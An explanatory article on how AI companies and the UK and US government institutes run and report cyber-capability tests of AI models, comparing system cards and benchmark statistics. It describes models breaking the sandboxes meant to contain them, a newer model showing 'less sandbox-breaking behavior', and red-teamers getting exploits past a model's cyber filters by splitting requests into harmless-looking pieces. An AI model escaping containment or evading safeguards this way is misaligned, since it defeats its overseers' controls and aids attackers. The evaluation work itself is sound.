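# How AI labs and government institutes report cyber test results, and what a difference between two models means

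## What is a cyber evaluation, and who publishes the results?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. It may test whether the model can find a flaw in software, write code that exploits it, or move from one machine to the next until it controls a network. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test many of the same models and publish their own findings. AISI has run cyber evaluations since 2023, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, its post on a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. It began by questioning models in a chat, then moved to security puzzles and later to simulated attacks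 on whole networks, to keep pace with the models' growing abilities.

A flaw by itself is of little use to an attacker, who also needs an exploit, which is working code that turns the flaw into access or control. Getting from a flaw to an exploit can take a lot of work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, points out that a proof of concept (an input that triggers the flaw and so shows the flaw is real) is no evidence that anyone could use the flaw to do harm. The most severe outcome of an exploit is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists.

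### The kinds of test

People in computer security set each other capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) long before language models could attempt them. For example, the target might be a small web service with an insecure login form, and the flag a random string in a file on the server. The model receives the address of the service and an instruction to retrieve the flag. If it gets past the login form, it can read the file and submit the flag. CAISI's collection, CTF-Archive, holds 285 difficult puzzles from a platform that Arizona State University developed. AISI sorts its own tasks by the skill they require, from "technical non-expert" to "expert".

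AISI concedes that even the hardest of these puzzles test one skill at a time. Many sets have also become saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the set to distinguish between them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on how quickly this happens: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

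In an exploit-building benchmark, the model is told where a flaw is and has to turn it into an exploit. ExploitGym, built by researchers at UC Berkeley and three other institutions, contains nearly 900 already fixed flaws from open-source projects, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and access to a copy of the program running on another machine. It must run its own code on that machine with a privilege the target should never grant, and use that privilege to read a freshly generated flag. A second model then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw, because exploiting an easier one would be evidence of a different skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets no credit for a partly completed exploit.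 *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) presents a benchmark that does give credit for intermediate stages.

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must attack through many linked steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) defines a range as a chain of machines, services and flaws arranged by experts, in which the attack starts from initial access to the network. In AISI's range The Last Ones, for instance, the model must get from initial access to control of a whole company network by surveying the network, breaking into one machine, and using what it gains there to reach the next. A model that fails an early step never reaches the later ones, so a low score may be due to a single obstacle and doesn't show whether the model could have completed the remaining steps.

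Ranges resemble real attacks more closely than puzzles do, but they are still easier than real attacks. UK AISI and CAISI name the main differences for the range The Last Ones: nobody defends the network, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately included a route through. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports on a newer range, where it added stronger security controls and did not plant a route. Researchers outside such institutions have fewer ranges to work with. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* that a shortage of open, reproducible ranges with several machines has held back systematic testing.

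Some tests fit none of these formats because their targets are real products. FrontierCyber, a set of challenges from the security firm Irregular, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model gets an objective that the testers can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, by having its experts set the model to work on a browser and an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but OpenAI forbade them to offer ideas or steer the research. Failure is harder to interpret in these tests than in a puzzle with a known solution, because the model may have missed a flaw or there may have been none within its reach.

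### One attempt, from start to score

A task is one problem in a benchmark, and an attempt is one try at it by one model. For a CTF task, the tester starts the target in an isolated environment, meant to keep the attack from reaching real systems, and gives the model its instructions. A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to tools such as a command line or a debugger and returns the output. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a simple scaffold, the ReAct agent that comes with the testing framework Inspect, in which the model reasons, issues a command, reads the result and repeats these steps. In ExploitGym, each model runs in the scaffold its developer recommends, which for Anthropic's Claude models is the company's coding tool, Claude Code.

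This loop needs a limit, usually a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one). CAISI allows one million "weighted" tokens for a CTF task. Each token the model writes counts in full, each token of new input counts for 23%, and every token of input, new or repeated, counts for a further 2%. That 2% has a noticeable effect because a scaffold commonly sends the whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose the model writes 400,000 tokens and takes in 10 million, of which 1 million are new. It has used 400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens, so it can continue a little longer. Other testers count messages instead, or stop the attempt after two hours.

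The attempt ends when the model submits the right flag, stops trying, or uses up the budget. A program compares the submitted string with the stored flag and records a success or a failure, so nobody has to judge whether the model's account of its attack is convincing.

A language model chooses its words partly at random and may fail a task it solved before, so testers repeat each task. AISI typically makes five or ten attempts at a puzzle. The share of attempts that succeed estimates pass@1, the chance of solving the task in one attempt. The benchmark score is usually the average of these shares over all the tasks. Pass@k is the chance of solving a task in at least one of k attempts.

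The choice between the two can change a score a good deal. Imagine a benchmark of four tasks, with five attempts at each, in which a model succeeds 5, 4, 1 and 0 times. Its average success rate is 50%. But it has solved three of the four tasks at least once, so a tester who counts solved tasks can report 75% from the same twenty attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

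pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and for the task that the model solves one time in five, five attempts give 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The formula works only task by task. Anyone who puts the benchmark average of 50% into it gets 97% for five attempts, a level this model could never reach if the fourth task is simply beyond it.

Which figure matters more depends on the attack. Someone with a private copy of the software can keep trying. Cheng and colleagues observe that an attacker in the field may have just one attempt, and then reliability matters more than an occasional success. OpenAI gives both pass@1 and pass@4 for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled programs without their source code. Irregular reports average success rates alongside the number of challenges solved at least once.

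A score also depends on which version of a model the tester ran, and several versions can share a name. A company saves many versions of a model during development, called checkpoints, and an outside tester may receive a different version from the one the public gets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a second checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which did better than the checkpoint AISI had tested earlier under the same name.

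A public product usually has two layers of safeguards: refusals that the developer trains into the model, and separate filters that block requests or answers. In safeguards-off testing, the tester uses the model without the filters. Otherwise a blocked request would count as a failure, and the score would mix up what the model can do with what the company lets it do. CAISI tested the US models in its GLM-5.2 assessment this way, but left the trained refusals in place. A safeguards-off score can therefore still fall short of a model's full ability if the model refuses some tasks. CAISI ran separate tests with the filters on to find out how far the public versions would comply with requests.

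### Who runs the tests and who publishes them

Building a benchmark, running it and publishing the score are separate jobs, often done by different people. The companies publish the most. A system card may contain scores on public benchmarks, results of the company's private tests and a summary of what outsiders found. Universities build many of the public benchmarks, but not always independently of the companies whose models they measure. Cheng and colleagues say that security researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to ExploitGym, and that Anthropic ran the trials of two of its own models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A benchmark with a university's name on it is therefore not automatically an outside test, though this doesn't make its scores wrong.

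AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It writes its own puzzles and builds its own ranges, and it consulted the National Cyber Security Centre on the recent ranges. It publishes results in blog posts and papers. It says it tracks cyber ability to help governments prepare.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. It describes itself as the US government's main contact for companies that want their commercial AI systems tested. Its job also includes assessing the AI systems of "adversary" countries, which is why so much of what it publishes concerns Chinese models.

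Companies also bring in outside testers. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, and its findings appear in both OpenAI's system card and Irregular's own post. Besides FrontierCyber, Irregular used CyScenarioBench, which has long, multi-stage tasks, and Atomic Challenges, a set of short, well-defined exercises. Outside testers need the company's cooperation to see a model before its public release. In its post, Irregular thanks OpenAI for the depth of testing it was able to do, which readers may want to keep in mind, though it is not a sign that the results are skewed.

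### What depends on the results

OpenAI has a set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, that ties dangerous abilities to the protections a model must have. In cybersecurity the levels that matter are "High" and, above it, "Critical". OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company placed a model at Critical for the first time. A model can qualify in either of two ways. It can, with no person helping, find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets, from start to finish, when a person has given it only a general goal. ("Hardened" means that the owner has added defences beyond the ordinary.)

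Neither condition includes a number, so no benchmark score is enough to show that a model meets them. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, and OpenAI based its judgement of Astra on both benchmarks and expert-led tests. As a result, it delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first planned to open the model's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints and monitoring of the model's work inside the company.

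Anthropic has responded to the same problem by splitting one model into two products. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber filters, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic covered both in a single system card. It kept the split for the 5.2 versions, by which time organisations could apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the benchmark table lists Mythos 5.2's cyber scores in the Fable column. Anthropic labels these scores, but a reader who misses the label will think the public product offers cyber abilities that its filters are meant to block.

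Governments use cyber evaluations to judge how far Chinese models are behind American ones. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, describes this gap by naming the US model of similar ability and the month that model was released. Both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. CAISI warns that users who do this can get round any safeguards the developer built in. For these models, the results of a test with safeguards off are therefore much closer to what an attacker can obtain. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

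## What do AI companies publish about their cyber tests?

A company can release a model without publishing any cyber results. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported none for GLM-5.2, so readers have to rely on outside testers for that model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with a cyber section that includes named benchmarks, scores and a verdict on risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Both companies chose the public benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

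Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 and published no scores for Fable 5.1, the version with cyber filters. It says the filters triggered in every cyber evaluation, so Fable would score almost exactly the same as its fallback, Claude Opus 4.8.

### The two cards side by side

| Stated in the text of the cyber section | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests (number of tasks) | ExploitBench (41), ExploitGym (869), SEC-Bench Pro (183), SRE-Bench (262), Sandbox Bench (22), a private update of ExploitBench (no number) | ExploitBench (41), ExploitGym (869), Firefox 147 (50), OSS-Fuzz (about 830) |
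| Attempts per task | ExploitBench 5, SRE-Bench 4 | ExploitBench 10 (5 in each of two modes), Firefox 147 5 |
| Limit on an attempt | ExploitGym: a token cap of unstated size, no time limit | ExploitBench: 300 turns; ExploitGym: 2 hours and 6 hours |
| Scaffold | Codex, for the expert-led tests only | ExploitBench: the one its makers supply |
| Filters | No statement | Off |
| Error bars | None | None |
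| Comparison models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 and Opus 5 |
| Outside tests of cyber ability | Irregular | None |
| Verdict | Critical, above High | Tier 1, the lower of two tiers |

Most of these tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, use known flaws. The Firefox 147 test, which Anthropic developed with Mozilla, gives the model 50 categories of crash that an older Claude model found in that version of the browser. The model must work out which crashes an attacker could use, then build an exploit that makes the browser's JavaScript engine copy a secret file. The engine runs without the browser's sandbox, the layer that normally confines such code. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

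In the OSS-Fuzz test, by contrast, the model has to find a flaw itself. The test is named after a Google project that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to make them crash. Anthropic uses about 830 of the project's entry points, drawn from 228 programs, and gives the model a fully patched version of each program with no hint of where to look. An attempt scores 0.2 for a crash that corrupts memory and 1.0 for control over what the program executes next. Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of attempts, which is no better than Mythos 5 (80.0%) or Opus 5 (79.4%). It reached the top score 17 times out of roughly 830 (2%), compared with 13 times for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic concludes that the new model is better at building exploits but about equal at finding flaws.

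Two of OpenAI's tests measure skills that Anthropic's four tests do not. In SRE-Bench, which tests reverse-engineering, a task counts as solved only if the model meets all six of its objectives. Within four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and Sol solved 68.7%. The 262 tasks come from just 19 programs, compiled and protected in different ways, so they are less varied than tasks from 262 separate programs would be. Sandbox Bench tests whether a model can break the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its own models: runtimes, which execute code; parsers, which read files; and proxies, which control outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and Sol broke one. Astra did best on the runtimes, breaking four of five, and broke five of the 14 parsers. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected programs while disclosure is in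 progress.

Hardly any of the cyber test results that AI companies publish measure defence. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, notes that Anthropic's headline cyber evaluations mostly measure offensive skills. When Compagna gave Claude Fable 5 a set of 200 real vulnerabilities to fix, its code passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks but the security tests on only 19.0%. Fable 5's high exploit scores therefore don't mean that it also writes safe code.

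Companies vary in how thoroughly they describe their procedures. Anthropic's most thorough description is of ExploitBench, where a model earns credit for up to 16 milestones on the way to a full exploit. Anthropic ran every task in two modes. In one, Mythos 5.1 worked until it stopped on its own. In the other, the scaffold prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early without a full exploit, which raised the average from 11.80 milestones to 12.61. Mythos 5.1 completed the exploit in 222 of 410 attempts (54%) across both modes, but the text doesn't give a separate count for each.

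OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. The gap between this score and Anthropic's 54% doesn't measure the difference between the models, because OpenAI gives a flaw full credit if any one of five attempts achieves arbitrary code execution, while Anthropic's figure is a share of single attempts.

ExploitGym results are even harder to compare across the two cards, although both companies ran the same 869 tasks. OpenAI capped the tokens but set no time limit, while Anthropic set a limit of two hours in one set of runs and six in another. Both companies present the scores as charts and state in the text only that the new model beats the old one. In Anthropic's runs, the model under test also serves as the judge that checks for the intended flaw, so a stronger model is also graded by a different judge. Anthropic doesn't specify whether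 it ran ExploitGym with standard defences on or off.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an error bar for a cyber score in its text, though both give error bars for other results in the same documents. OpenAI includes 95% confidence intervals with its results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests, ± 0.73%. Readers can roughly estimate the error for Firefox 147 themselves, because they know the number of tasks, attempts and successes, but they can't do this for ExploitGym because neither company states how many attempts it made per task.

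OpenAI's cyber section does not mention filters. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it is standard to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards that ship with the public models. OpenAI probably did the same.

### OpenAI's tests on a real browser and operating system

OpenAI's expert-led tests come closest to measuring what an attacker would want, which is a working exploit built from new flaws in software that people use. The targets included a browser and an operating system kernel (the core program that controls the machine). Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at its "Ultra" reasoning setting. It had web access, the target's source code, debuggers and similar tools, and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the problem in parallel.

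In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days and combine them into an exploit that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra found several zero-days and within 12 hours had used one to gain higher privileges. That exploit was local, so an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the computer to use it.

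Partway through the browser test, someone had to notice the missing protections and set a new goal. But the rules barred the experts from offering ideas, and a new goal helps much less than a hint about where to look. The correction also makes the result more convincing than the first success alone, because the final exploit worked against the version the public uses.

The tests are less informative about how often Astra would succeed. OpenAI describes two successes but doesn't say how many attempts were made or list any targets on which Astra failed. It also reports no run of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, so the tests don't show how much of what Astra can do is new. OpenAI withholds the product names and configurations to protect systems that may remain unpatched, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

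### What Irregular's report adds

Readers can rarely compare a company's summary of an outside test with the tester's own account, but they can for Irregular's work on Astra. OpenAI's card gives the main totals. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and Sol solved six. Irregular breaks the results down further, and most of the added detail is about the older model.

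| Success rates from Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Also in OpenAI's card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | No |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | No |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | No |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% | Yes |
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% | Astra only |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | Astra only |
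| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% | Astra only |

Without the missing baselines, readers of OpenAI's card can't tell how much Astra improved on Sol in evasion (avoiding detection) or network attack. Irregular's figures show that the two models scored almost the same at evasion, though a reader who sees only Astra's 52% might assume it was part of the general advance. In network attack, Astra's 100% was a gain of six points, because Sol was already close to the maximum.

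Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular sorts the challenges by *predicted* difficulty, and its predictions for these two models were evidently poor below the Elite level. Irregular doesn't publish how many challenges each level contains, but OpenAI reports that there are seven Elite challenges, which is a small sample for judging where Astra's limit lies.

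Irregular is also more precise about what the attacks achieved. OpenAI mentions zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. According to Irregular, the browser attack ran with the content sandbox disabled, and an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary installation. On the phone, an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. The database flaw, which was more serious, let anyone with network access to a vulnerable server run commands on it with the privileges of the database process, and the attack worked on the latest release at the time. Some details appear only in OpenAI's version, including Sol's six solved scenarios and an estimate that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol.

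Neither document discloses whether OpenAI paid for the work, whether OpenAI could edit Irregular's text, or how many attempts the models had at each challenge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, opens its summary of a test of Claude Mythos 5.2 with a note on independence, which explains that the agreement was unpaid, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR also dates its observations to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release, and identifies the early version it tested. Its test concerned AI research rather than hacking, but a cyber tester could publish the same information.

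In the cyber section of the 5.1 card, Anthropic's outside contractors report on Fable's filters, not on what Mythos can do without them. Trajectory Labs tried for about 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests, to get exploits for known flaws out of Fable 5.1, and never got a complete one from Fable alone. In four sessions the testers did get an exploit by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and no working exploit from 24 files with known flaws. These results are evidence about how safe the public product is, but they are not an outside check on Anthropic's claims about the model's ability.

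### From scores to a verdict

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower of its two tiers, and two days later OpenAI placed Astra at Critical. These labels can't be used to rank the two models, because the companies define their levels differently. Anthropic's Tier 1 covers models that give meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depend on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself, develop new offensive methods, and adapt in order to keep its access.

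Even perfect scores on Anthropic's four published tests would not show that a model had reached Tier 2. Three begin with a known flaw or crash, and OSS-Fuzz ends when the model controls the program's execution. None of the tests has the model carry out an operation from beginning to end or try to stay inside a network. Anthropic writes that it has "yet to see novel offensive capability", but the card doesn't describe a test behind that statement. Anthropic also writes that the model is getting closer to Tier 2. Although it placed the model in a lower tier, it found the scores high enough to justify extra filters on the public version.

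OpenAI's evidence fits its threshold better. Its expert-led tests directly address the first route to Critical, unaided zero-day exploits against hardened systems. However, OpenAI also reports that Irregular, the only outside tester of Astra's cyber ability in the card, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be correct. The targets may have differed, and Irregular's test environments had no public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and dozens of subagents. The Critical rating still depends on tests that OpenAI designed, ran and judged, though OpenAI had little commercial reason to stretch the evidence, since Critical is the more restrictive label.

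In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews each major system card, describes how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz was discussing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers dangers such as biological weapons, and thinks the method usually leads to good decisions. The criticism applies equally to the cyber tiers, because Anthropic names no score at which a model would move from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Readers therefore can't tell how close Mythos 5.1 is to the boundary between them.

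### How the tests change from one card to the next

OpenAI changed most of its cyber tests between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. It retired its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench because both were saturated, and dropped VulnLMP in favour of the expert-led work and new benchmarks, SRE-Bench and Sandbox Bench. It kept ExploitBench and SEC-Bench Pro but changed how it scored both. For ExploitBench, it adopted a metric closer to the public leaderboard's, which raised scores slightly. In SEC-Bench Pro, a model searches for flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. OpenAI added an AI agent to check which flaw the model had triggered, because it judged that the public grader couldn't do this reliably. Scores from the two models' cards are therefore not directly comparable, and the comparisons inside Astra's card are a better measure of its progress over Sol.

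This turnover happens because models come close to the maximum score on existing benchmarks. According to the research group Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks first used to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were so close to saturation that they hid a large difference in the models' ability to build exploits. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough, so the company described the zero-days the model had found. ExploitBench and ExploitGym then provided harder tests. The news site The Decoder reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview 69% and Opus 4.8 40%. Three months later, Astra scored 100% on the same benchmark.

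OpenAI suspects that Astra's familiarity with old, published flaws inflated this perfect score. It therefore built its private update of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution far more often than Sol on these newer flaws, and also used two zero-days. The update is better evidence of skill than the original benchmark, but other companies can't run it.

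Anthropic retired CyberGym, a public test of reproducing known flaws, for the same reason that OpenAI dropped its CTFs. The Firefox 147 test has stayed in use longer and shows roughly how the Claude models have improved. Anthropic reported in April that Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and that Mythos Preview had produced 181. Mythos 5.1 has since scored 245 out of 250, so a successor can improve by at most five exploits. Mozilla had also patched all these flaws by April, and Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June, so the model may have seen the fixes. The contents of another test, OSS-Fuzz, have changed under the same name. Anthropic described it in April as a set of roughly a thousand repositories, and in September as about 830 entry points from 228 projects.

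When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it promoted a different result. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the benchmark, CVE Rediscovery, as containing 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. Pogorelec calls this a relative increase of 10.2%. The same difference can be reported as a gain of 8.3 percentage points or a 44% fall in the number of vulnerabilities missed, so a company can choose whichever figure suits its announcement.

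The release also came with praise from users. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the "vulnerability discovery metrics" of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox. Anthropic also cited an unnamed security firm, which found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Both reports concern real software, which is an advantage over a benchmark of published flaws. But Grinstead didn't specify the metrics or say whether the two scans covered the same code with the same budget, and a scan with a larger budget could find more bugs even if the model were no better.

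## What do the UK and US government institutes publish?

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones. AISI and CAISI each test models from several companies with one procedure, so they are the obvious places to look for a comparison of a Claude model and a GPT model under the same conditions. AISI mostly publishes short blog posts, sometimes with a longer paper attached. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is 21 pages long and has an appendix on methods.

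AISI's willingness to compare models has varied. In 2024 it published evaluations of individual named models. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 systems, AISI said it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Its 2026 posts do compare specific models, often in the title.

### AISI's puzzles

AISI calls its puzzles "narrow" tasks because each one tests a specific skill in a self-contained setup. The skills include finding and exploiting flaws, reverse-engineering, web attacks and cryptography. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the suite had 95 tasks when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It had 96 by July. The Decoder reports that two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced tasks. Irregular also tested GPT-6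 Astra with OpenAI, so AISI and OpenAI use some of the same outside experts.

AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the four difficulty tiers by the human experience they require. "Technical non-expert" tasks require a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. To compare new models with old ones, AISI uses a fixed subset of 70 tasks: 18 technical non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert. An average over this subset mostly reflects the easier skills, because 43 of the tasks come from the two lower tiers and the expert tasks make up only 11% of the score.

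AISI now gives a model five attempts at each task. Each attempt can use up to 50 million tokens on practitioner and expert tasks, and up to 2.5 million on easier ones. Models older than GPT-5 had ten attempts at the easier tasks, so the points in a single chart aren't all based on the same number of attempts.

AISI also applies the 2.5 million token limit to harder tasks when measuring progress over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. In the July post, AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens to check whether this choice affected its conclusions. The open-weight models still matched the same older closed models.

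In the expert tier, two models' scores can differ by only a few successful attempts. Digital Watch reports that in the April test, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. All four scores are consistent with 21 tasks and five attempts at each. If those numbers are right, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. The Decoder wrote that GPT-5.5 had edged out Mythos Preview, which would be a lead of only three successes.

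### The Last Ones and its shaded bands

The simulated company network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), and the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps fall into nine milestones and include stealing login details and reverse-engineering. The model works through a ReAct agent with the tools in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes security software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In a testimonial in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, published by the security firm SpecterOps, AISI thanks the firm for helping to design and build the ranges.

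A model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in three of its ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten by the end of the month. AISI also publishes the average number of steps completed, which is often more informative because it includes failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best model in that post, averaged 16.

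A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed it in April, although a newer version of Mythos Preview later did. AISI noted that Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. It had not reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

In its charts for The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps against the tokens spent and shades the area between the worst and the best attempt. The shading shows how much single attempts vary, though readers can easily mistake it for a confidence interval. A confidence interval tends to narrow as the tester adds attempts, because the average becomes more certain, while the gap between the worst and the best attempt can only stay the same or grow. Two models with overlapping bands may still have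 clearly different averages.

The width of such a band also depends on the number of attempts. If ties are rare, the span between the lowest and the highest of n attempts covers, on average, a share of

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

of the results that the model would produce in the long run. That comes to 67% for five attempts, 82% for ten and 88% for fifteen.

AISI's April chart mixes results from ten, 15 and five attempts. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten attempts up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that point. This drop alone can narrow their bands and shift their average lines. AISI marks the change with a dashed line and lists the number of attempts in the caption.

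Shading means something different in some of AISI's other charts. In its May post on the pace of progress, the bands contain the central 50% and 95% of the estimates AISI got by repeatedly redrawing tasks and attempts at random from its data. For the Trends Report, AISI used standard errors and normally ran ten attempts per task. Readers can tell which kind of band a chart uses only from its caption.

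### CAISI's report on GLM-5.2

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026. Each chapter of results opens with a summary that compares CAISI's verdict and findings with the claims of Z.ai, the model's developer. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had created and considered free of leaked answers. Z.ai had made no claims about the model's cyber ability for CAISI to check.

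The appendix contains a table in which nearly every score has a standard error. These are CAISI's cyber results for the four models with complete data:

| Score in % ± standard error | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

Different models lead the two benchmarks. Mythos Preview scores 16.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 at building exploits but 4.9 points lower at puzzles, so either column alone gives a misleading picture of which model is the better hacker. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fifth model, CAISI reports 32% on CTF-Archive without a standard error and notes that it estimated the score from a subset of the tasks.

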